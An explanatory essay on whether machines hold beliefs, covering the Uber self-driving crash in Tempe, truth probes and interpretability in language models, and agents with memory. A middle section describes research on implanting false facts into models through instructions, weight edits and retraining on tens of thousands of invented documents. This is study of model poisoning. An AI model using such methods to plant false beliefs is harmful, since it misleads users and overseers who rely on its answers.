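The system sensed its surroundings with cameras, eight radars and a lidar unit on the roof, which measured distances with laser light. It combined their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It gave priority to some sensors over others and to recent observations over older ones.

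The system also recorded each object's successive positions and calculated its speed and heading. It predicted where the object would go from this tracking history and from a "goal" that depended on the object's label. A vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of following the lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either. The system could still predict from her speed that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

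The planning software followed a route that Uber had mapped in advance, and changed the car's speed or steering if an object's predicted path crossed the car's own. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or one that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then did not brake for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have helped, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

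### The last six seconds

The NTSB gives these times, speeds and labels:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Not in the car's path |
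| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Not in the car's path |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Collision imminent; one-second delay begins |
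| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly before the emergency because its planned route included a right turn, not in reaction to her. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

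Herzberg was moving steadily towards the car's lane, but each time the system changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, as if a new object had appeared where she was. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane to the left of the car's, which was 13.6 feet wide. At an illustrative walking speed of 5 feet per second, she would cross that lane in 2.7 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.2 seconds before impact, which fits the log well. At the 3.9-second mark, the lidar had been detecting her for 1.3 seconds, long enough for her to walk six or seven feet, but her current label was only 0.3 seconds old. The car was still about 243 feet away, and braking within the system's own limits would have stopped it in roughly 140 feet.

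The system's rule for assigning goals also led to wrong predictions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the system to use a little history, but it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles. Uber later changed both rules, so that the software keeps an object's history when its label changes and can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. Uber had also made other changes, so the simulation can't isolate the effect of the lost history.

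### What "the car believed there was a bicycle" would mean

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the system labeled the object "bicycle". If we read that label as a belief that there was a bicycle ahead, the belief would be true, because Herzberg was pushing one. But the category was meant for bicyclists, and a tenth of a second later the system predicted that the object would travel along its lane. The label therefore worked more like "someone is riding a bicycle", which was false.

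It is also unclear whether the belief would belong to the classifier, which produced the label, the planner, which worked from a picture of the surrounding objects and their predicted paths, or the whole car, judged by how it drove. The three were inconsistent several times. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the label was "bicycle", the planner's picture showed a stationary object outside the car's path, and the car drove on as if the road were empty. At 1.5 seconds, the label was only "other", but the planner had a route around the object. At 1.2 seconds, the planner's picture included an imminent collision, but the car did not brake.

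The questions about evidence, inference and explanation have different answers. The log is good evidence of what label the classifier produced, but a label is evidence of a belief about the road only if the rest of the system uses it as a belief. The system combined the label "bicycle" with the object's position to set a goal, and the label had few other effects. The system could not combine it with the object's earlier positions, because it had stopped using them when the label changed to "bicycle". In this respect the label resembles Stich's subdoxastic states, which lead to only a few conclusions. The label explains why the system predicted a path along the lane, but we can give this explanation without mentioning belief.

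The planner's picture is a better candidate for a belief. It combined the map, the car's route and the predicted paths of many objects, and it could make the car steer or brake. The planned route around the object 1.5 seconds before the crash is evidence that the picture contained an obstacle. The picture also explains why the car had not reacted earlier, since it had no need to brake for something that would stay in the next lane. But a person who believed Herzberg would stay there would have been surprised to see her get closer, and would have reconsidered. The system could not learn from its mistakes this way, because each change of label removed the positions that would have shown its predictions were wrong. "The planner's picture had a stationary object in the next lane" explains what the car did at that moment as well as "the planner believed the object would stay there", and it doesn't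 suggest that the planner could notice its mistake.

The whole car comes closest to satisfying the behavioural premise, because it steers and stops. But its behaviour was poor evidence of any belief. Driving on at 44 miles per hour fits "nothing is there" as well as "a bicycle is keeping to its lane", and when the car slowed for the turn, an observer might have thought it was being cautious. During the one-second delay, the car gave no outward sign that its planner had registered an impending collision. People can also freeze when they see a crash coming, but they can tell us afterwards what they thought.

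It's also unclear what counts as the whole system. Uber's design relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, so we could include her, just as the man is part of the system in the systems reply to the Chinese room argument. She had beliefs, but none about Herzberg until it was too late to prevent the crash. If we leave her out, the car as a whole used information about Herzberg in some ways and not in others, and it's hard to find one belief that fits everything it did.

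### How the wording affects an inquiry

Reports of the crash attributed the failure to either the whole car or its perception system. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster, wrote that the SUV "did not recognize her as a jaywalking pedestrian". *Uber's Self-Driving Car Didn't Know Pedestrians Could Jaywalk* described the car as having "changed its mind" about the pedestrian. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the NTSB's preliminary findings, blamed the perception system.

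The car's sensors registered Herzberg's successive positions, and the NTSB could trace her path from their data. The information was lost between classification and path prediction. When the system gave her a new label, it could no longer use her old positions to predict her path. An engineer told only that the car did not know she was crossing might ask for better sensors, which would not by themselves have fixed that rule.

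"The classifier knew there was a bicycle" has the opposite fault. The system used the label mainly to select a goal, and that goal made the prediction worse. The sentence wrongly suggests that the label was knowledge the system could have used more generally, and that the planner ignored it.

Blaming perception is more specific but incomplete. The classifier failed to settle on the right label, but if the object's history had been kept, the path predictor might have detected that something was crossing the road even without that label.

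The NTSB is not entirely consistent on this point. In one passage it says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, which would put the gap in the classifier. Later it says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, which would put the gap in the path predictor. The second explanation fits better with the docket, which describes software that could predict a path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk if it kept identifying her as one.

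The NTSB mostly describes the software with verbs such as "detected", "classified" and "predicted", which name particular operations. Its language is closer to everyday psychology when it says that after each change of label the system "perceived the pedestrian as a new object". A reader could replace "perceived" with the mechanism without losing any meaning, because the NTSB explains in the same sentence that the system was not considering the object's location history.

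The NTSB did not treat the software as responsible. Its regulations prevent it from assigning fault or blame, so it names a probable cause and contributing factors instead. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against operator complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the actions of the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (Transport Topics,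 2019). In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

The knowledge that matters to these findings is people's knowledge. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies. People at Uber therefore knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of a block, although the software did not include this as a possible goal for them. So the NTSB faulted the company for not managing an "anticipated safety risk". Saying "the car didn't know about jaywalkers" would hide this too, because it makes a design decision sound like something a driver had not learned.

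### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have since replaced many hand-written rules with trained networks, but separate components remain. In early self-driving systems, a programmer decided how the software would represent each object, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two main components. One combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a set of objects, along with embeddings, lists of numbers that a network learns to use during training. The other is a vision-language model, trained on images and text, which interprets more complex scenes. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both passing their results to a decoder that produces driving actions and predictions about other road users. Waymo (2026)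 still describes this division as "thinking fast and slow". Gravell's *Waymo AI* adds that a separate safety validator checks the model in the car.

An object in such a system can still have a label, but the later stages also receive embeddings, which may carry information that the label leaves out. A wrong label may therefore do less damage than it did in Tempe. It is also harder to tell what information has passed between components, because the numbers in an embedding don't come with names such as "bicycle" or "stationary".

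A single trained network lacks even these divisions. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents a Waymo research model called EMMA, which takes in images, a command such as "turn left" and a record of the car's recent movement, and outputs the points the car should drive through next. In an end-to-end system like this, engineers don't specify a classifier that passes a label to a planner. The whole network is the obvious candidate for holding a belief, but only because its parts are harder to pick out. It could still fail to use a pedestrian's earlier positions, and investigators would find no written rule that explained why.

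They could look for such a failure by running the network again on altered versions of the recorded scene. In one version the pedestrian would keep walking towards the car's lane, and in another she would have stood still throughout, but both would end with the same final image. If the network planned the same route each time, it would not be using her movement, whatever it had registered about her. The test would also be useful for Waymo's design. A decoder that outputs both predictions and actions might correctly predict that a pedestrian will cross and still steer the car into her path. Saying that the car knew she was crossing would then repeat the mistake of crediting Uber's classifier with knowledge.

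## Belief-like states inside a language model

The label "bicycle" in Uber's log was easy to read because a programmer had created it, but a language model has no such labels. Researchers who want to know what the model treats as true can ask it or look for signs of truth and falsity in its internal activity.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each one into an embedding, or list of numbers. The embeddings go through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the result. The model uses the last token's final embedding to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model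 assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To produce a longer text, the computer picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people track the truth about some things. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it predict text, though the reply shows only that this is possible.

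### What a probe reads

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the truth of a sentence, from a model's internal activity. A linear probe for truth calculates

p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers for one token at one layer, usually the last token of the sentence. The probe receives only these numbers, not the sentence itself. It multiplies each number by the matching weight in the list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability with the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A unit in Hinton and Sejnowski's 1983 network calculates its probability the same way. Researchers set w and b using sentences they have labelled true or false, then test the probe on others. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the further a sentence's activity lies along that direction, the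 higher the probability it gets.

If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a high probability, that shows only that someone with labelled examples can decode truth from this layer, not that the model believes the sentence. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to the output. Even then, the network could be using the information for one narrow purpose, whereas a belief would have to combine with other states and affect many kinds of answer.

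A probe can accurately classify sentences as true or false using a direction in a layer's activity that the model doesn't use to answer. Suppose a layer's activity h consists of two numbers, and the probe calculates the probability that a sentence is true as p = σ(w·h + b), with w = (2, 0) and b = 0. "Paris is in France" produces h = (1, 3), so p = σ(2) = 0.88, while "Paris is in Spain" produces h = (−1, −3), so p = 0.12. Suppose the probe classifies 950 of 1,000 such sentences correctly. Setting the first number to zero for every sentence removes the probe's direction, so its output is always 0.5. But if the later layers answer "true" or "false" according to the sign of the second number alone, the model's answers to all 1,000 sentences stay the same.

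The probe decoded truth from a direction the network wasn't using. We can't conclude that the network doesn't use truth, because the second number carries it too. A real network may hold the same information in several places, or rebuild it in a later layer, much as other brain areas seem to have taken over when researchers silenced LIP. If reversing the sign of the second number reverses the answers, the network uses that number to answer true-or-false questions. The number would still be a poor candidate for a belief that Paris is in France if reversing it didn't change the network's answer about which currency to take to Paris.

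### Truth probes before 2025

In one of the best-known early experiments, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves in Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then used probes to identify from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one wrong square per board. The result depended on the researchers' choice of concepts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that describing the game in terms of "my turn" and "your turn", instead of black and white, gave very different results.

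Truth is harder to probe for than the colour of a square. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported truth probes with high accuracy in 2023, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the test sentences contained a negation. The data included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the level of guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. The original probes may have detected something like whether the words of a sentence belong together, which is a good guide to truth only when the sentence contains no negation.

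In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried a method that didn't require labelling statements as true or false. They looked for a direction in the model's activations along which the probabilities of different statements fit together, as a coherent believer's would. This method also failed on negations. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that many properties besides truth pass such a test, such as being believed by most Westerners.

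Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then looked for a truth direction that would work across different kinds of statement, and tested whether changing the model's activity along it changed the model's answers. Friedman and Duede take these results to show that such changes can make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse. Yet even for simple statements about cities, the direction differed between plain sentences and negated ones. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later proposed two directions, a general one for truth and another that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

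Some probes may fail on negations because the network represents truth along two directions. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activity is h = t·g + t·n·q, where g and q are perpendicular directions of length 1. For plain sentences h = t(g + q), so a probe trained only on them may learn w = g + q. For negated sentences h = t(g − q), so w·h = t(1 − 1) = 0. With b = 0, the probe gives every negated sentence a probability of 0.5, even though the network still represents their truth along g. This doesn't explain why further training on negations didn't help, since a linear probe trained on both kinds of sentence should find g.

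### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Because of these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

The standard of accuracy requires the beliefs we decode to be mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to be right. True beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well, and if its "beliefs" were mostly false, something else would have to explain its performance. We can test accuracy only on settled matters, so a test set can't include unsettled claims such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins", though we might want to know whether the model believes them.

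Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent, to survive rephrasing and to extend to combinations of sentences. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. For example, they know that the number of stars in the Milky Way must be odd or even without knowing the number.

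Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for every subject, from cities to numbers. It would be odd to say that Mary believes something only if a neuroscientist could read all her beliefs in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement, and say that what counts as meeting it will change as methods improve. It seems best to treat uniformity as a standard for useful measurements of beliefs, not for the beliefs themselves.

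The last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the representation, along with other information, when working out what to say. In Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined test, someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. Researchers then shift the model's internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. The direction we removed in the example above meets the accuracy standard but fails this one.

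Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on language models. An economist can pay someone for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive money and may have no use for it. Herrmann and Levinstein also wrote in 2024 that language models don't plan over the long term. That is less true of the language-model agents that now carry out long tasks with software tools, so researchers have more behaviour to study.

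### Giving a model a false fact

A direct way to study how a model holds a claim is to give it one and see what it does. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of giving a model false claims, mainly using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The first was to put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 versions. The second was to edit the parts of the network that seemed to store the relevant fact. The third was to retrain the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from the plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

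One of the false claims was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, rather than 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. To test how firmly the model held the claim, they told it that its training had included false information and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim for four turns.

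Models given the claim in their instructions and models retrained on it both used it in related tasks, but the edited models mostly didn't. Under pressure, the instructed models often abandoned the claim, while the retrained models usually kept it and argued back, except when it was absurd. The model retrained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a test with a different retrained model, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference. These results depend partly on the scoring, because Claude 4 Sonnet judged the answers and the reported rates exclude ambiguous ones, in which a model showed no clear commitment.

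The researchers then tested the implanted claims with a linear truth probe that they had trained on ordinary facts. After either instructions or retraining, the probe tended to classify the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the claim was among the most absurd. Its results were therefore similar for claims that the model would defend in an argument and claims that it would soon give up, so the probe alone was not enough to establish what the model believed.

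Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes to tell false statements from true ones. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including nearly all of those that came from instructions. After retraining, however, the probes missed every false claim about events later than the model's original training data, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. But a probe that detects a false claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of this.

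### The words a model is ready to say

The implanted facts show how a claim affects the whole model's answers. In a newer study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues traced such effects to particular directions inside the model. They looked for representations that Claude, Anthropic's language model, could put into words if the occasion arose. Anthropic's July 2026 introduction to the study, *A global workspace in language models*, compares these representations to the brain activity a reader has access to, as opposed to the activity that adjusts her posture.

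Their method, the Jacobian lens, needs no labelled sentences. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activity h would alter the final layer's activity, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Gurnee and colleagues combined J with the model's own rule for converting final activity into token probabilities to get a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are usually active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. The researchers call this part of the activity the J-space.

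When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed a similar unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

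They also checked whether the answers depended on activity outside the J-space. They located each intermediate idea by a different method and split its representation into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer to the expected one in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28 per cent. When the researchers stopped the outside part from having any effect through the J-space, the second figure fell to 6 per cent. This addresses a problem in the two-number example, where a later layer might have rebuilt the information we removed.

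Their clearest evidence that a network can carry information without using it came from passages in Spanish and other languages. The word for the passage's language appeared in the J-space about equally often in four tasks: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and checking whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model now identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. A probe for "Spanish" would have given the same reading in all four tasks, even though the swap affected only two.

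Whether the length of a line of text appeared in the J-space depended on the task. When the model was continuing a passage with lines of a fixed length, it broke them at roughly the right point, but no number appeared there. When someone asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". After the researchers swapped the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties, it answered "65", but the same swap didn't change where it broke the lines. The first state resembles one of Stich's subdoxastic states, because it guides a single activity and isn't in a form that the model can report. The second comes closer to having his two marks of belief, access and integration, because the model can report the number and also work out the first letter of its name.

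In a test that applied different questions to the same countries, months, animals and numbers, the basic swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and a double-strength swap in 101. Most failures occurred when the original word had been only weakly active. The method can also find only ideas with one-token names. Anthropic was studying its own models, but *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team for language models, of some of the findings on another model.

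A more basic limitation is that a word in the J-space isn't a claim. Gurnee and colleagues point out that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" there doesn't show how the model connects them. Nor does it show that the model takes anything to be true. When they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space, but Claude had no reason to believe anything about oranges. We can have an idea in mind while believing, doubting or imagining something about it, and the lens doesn't distinguish between these.

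### Whether looking inside is enough

In "Propositional Interpretability in AI" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for filling this gap. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or intending that is directed at a proposition, for example that Paris is in France. Propositional interpretability explains what an AI system does by attributing such attitudes to it, as we do with people. Mechanistic interpretability explains the system's behavior by how its internal parts work, and the Jacobian lens is mainly a mechanistic method. Many researchers hope to find beliefs mechanistically, by looking for an internal representation that does what a belief does.

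Friedman and Duede think both kinds of interpretability depend on studying behaviour. Their main argument uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent and plan her whole case around it without believing it. Acceptance can guide behaviour, fit with her other commitments and apply to many subjects, so it could meet much the same standards as belief. But a belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. We can tell whether the barrister believes her client is innocent or only accepts it by changing the evidence or the stakes and watching what she does, but a probe trained on true and false sentences isn't designed to distinguish the two.

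The experiments with implanted facts support this argument. The Llama models that had a false claim in their instructions acted on it until someone challenged them, which looks more like acceptance than belief. The model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems and then rejected it in a text doesn't fit either description well. Friedman and Duede mention another possibility, that a believer's beliefs are divided into fragments and different fragments guide it in different contexts. Telling these possibilities apart would require testing models in a much wider range of situations, not just with one kind of question.

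But behaviour alone would not have shown that only two of the four language tasks depended on the word "Spanish", because Claude did all four correctly before the swap. The researchers discovered this by changing Claude's internal activity and then observing its behaviour. Friedman and Duede recommend combining internal methods with tests of behaviour across many contexts, and the strongest studies already do some of this. Their objection applies most strongly to treating a probe's output as a belief without such tests.

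Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether language models represent the world from the question of whether they are disposed to act. They consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: an internal state must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, and so have robust internal representations. They are less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act, which most theories also require for belief. Models' behaviour in games suggests plans and goals, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive. They also think that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot built on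 it. If they are right, a belief may require features of both the model and the chatbot.

### Where a belief would belong

These results give us little reason to attribute beliefs to a direction or a layer. If the "Spanish" direction itself believed that the passage was in Spanish, it presumably believed this in all four tasks, but the belief had no detectable effect in two of them. We can describe all the results more simply, without attributing a belief to the direction, by saying that the model has registered the language in a form that it uses to answer questions about the passage but not to continue it.

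The J-space as a whole doesn't seem a better candidate, even though many processes in the network draw on it. It doesn't answer questions by itself, and it isn't a separate piece of the network. Dehaene and colleagues point out that it uses the same units that carry the rest of the model's information, whereas their theory of the human brain predicts cells specialised for sharing information widely. The J-space is closer to a format in which the model keeps some of its information. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares a catalogue of a network's circuits to a parts list for an engine, which doesn't explain how the engine works. A list of active words likewise gives too little information about what the model will do with them.

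Experiments with implanted facts support the same conclusion, although less decisively. Editing the parts of a model associated with a fact often changed one consequence of the fact without making the model's answers coherent, whereas retraining on a large collection of documents worked much better. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the editing method works on single short statements and the researchers had to break a detailed story into pieces to use it. A better editing method might succeed, but the evidence for a belief would still be what the edited model said and did.

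One can reasonably argue that the retrained model believes cakes bake at 450°F. Attributing this belief to it lets us predict what it will write in a recipe, how it will program an oven and what it will say to someone who disagrees. We could not predict these things from any single direction yet found in the network. On the dispositional account, the model has the right sort of dispositions for belief, though nearly all of them concern producing text. On the representational account, the model's internal activity could carry the belief, as Mary's brain carries hers. The model's answers about the inverse cube law conflicted, so it would be more accurate to say when the model uses the law than to say that it believes it.

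## An agent built from a language model, memory and tools

When researchers retrained a Llama model to accept a false oven temperature, the claim had to go into its weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. A language-model agent can also keep a claim outside its weights. It is a language model joined to instructions, memory and tools so that it can carry out tasks, and it typically has six parts:

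- The trained weights determine how the model continues any text. They stay fixed while the agent works.
- The instructions are a text from the developer that sets out the agent's job and its limits.
- The current text is everything the model reads when it picks the next token, including the instructions, the conversation so far and anything the agent's program has added.
- The stored memory is a file that remains after a conversation ends. The program copies lines from it into the current text.
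- The search tool looks something up outside the agent, for instance on the web, and returns text.
- The checker is a program or second model that accepts or rejects a draft before it takes effect.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, compare the language model in such an agent to a cerebral cortex. Their main example is the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent's observations are stored as English sentences in a "memory stream". The model scores them for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions and writes a plan for the day. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, sees a wider move towards modular designs, and organises his own around a long-term memory.

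Suppose Mary told her agent last month that the town library had moved from Bridge Street to Mill Road, and the program wrote this in the memory file. The model's training data came from before the move. If someone asks the model where the library is without giving it the file, it assigns "Bridge" a probability of 0.9 as the next word and "Mill" only 0.01. With the line from the file in the current text, the figures are 0.02 and 0.95. (All these numbers are invented.)

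Mary now asks the agent to send a book back to the library. Its instructions allow it to book couriers. The program searches the memory file for "library" and copies the line about the move into the current text. The model drafts an order for Mill Road but adds the Bridge Street postcode, which it learned in training. The checker compares the street with the postcode and rejects the order. The model then uses the search tool to find the right postcode, and the checker accepts the second draft. The courier takes the book to Mill Road, and the agent tells Mary where it went.

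### Who believes that the library has moved

On the dispositional account, the whole agent is the best candidate for believing that the library is on Mill Road, because it says so and sends the book there, while the memory file does neither. The model alone would answer "Bridge Street", so if it believes anything about the address, it believes that the library is still on Bridge Street. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that for an agent, to believe something is most plausibly to have a sentence to that effect in its memory stream, since the agent's design gives such sentences the right influence on what it does. On this view, the belief belongs to the agent even though the sentence is in the file. Some dispositionalists, such as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, say that belief also requires being disposed to have conscious experiences. On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent without consciousness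 could still be a borderline believer.

The representational account requires something in the agent that represents the library as being on Mill Road and plays the role of a belief. The line in the file has the right content, but it does nothing until the program copies it into the current text. The model then draws the inferences, and the courier tool carries out the result. No single component plays the whole role, so if there is a belief here, it belongs to the agent. The first draft had the wrong postcode because the weights still carry the old address. Someone who knows that a friend has moved may also write the old postcode from habit, and we don't conclude that she thinks the friend still lives there.

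The interpretation account gives the same result. If we assume the agent believes the library is on Mill Road, we can predict both the courier order and the message to Mary. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue similarly about a Smallville agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there, and without the goal, little connects these conversations. The model alone is harder to interpret because it gives one address when given Mary's file and another without it.

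### The bare model and the systems around it

Murray Shanahan has said that a bare language model doesn't really know anything. Some readers took this to mean that no system built on one could have beliefs, but he rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). Like Bennett and Hacker, he draws on Wittgenstein, and he says he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", not what language models ultimately are.

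A bare language model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan is willing to say that the model encodes knowledge, but he thinks it is misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs, because the word "belief" originally applies to people and animals that act.

A chatbot is a better candidate for holding beliefs, since it produces replies and takes turns with a user. Shanahan finds it natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" you wrote a certain paper, but he would not use the word without caveats. Unlike a person, a simple chatbot can't go and look whether a pot across the room is full of water. He thinks less caution is needed as we add images, then tools for fetching web pages or running code, and then a robot body or an avatar in a game-like world.

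Mary's agent is partway up this scale. It can't walk to Mill Road, but it looked up a postcode and changed its order because of what it found. This matters more than how many parts it has, because a search tool would give us no more reason to speak of belief if the model ignored the results. The agent could also have checked whether the library had moved, but it relied on what Mary said.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute beliefs more readily than Shanahan does. They conclude that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs, including agents like those in Smallville, which perceive and act only through text. Shanahan could still accept much of what Goldstein and Levinstein say about representations inside the language model. A model on its own could represent where the library is, even if "believes" fits better once the model is part of a system that acts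 on the address and can find out that it was wrong.

### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a written record much as Mary's agent does. He writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks in the notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

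Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person could look up as a belief. Otto's notebook entries count because he always has the notebook with him and regularly consults it, can easily find what he needs, and automatically trusts what he reads. They are less sure whether he must also have accepted the information earlier and recorded it for that reason.

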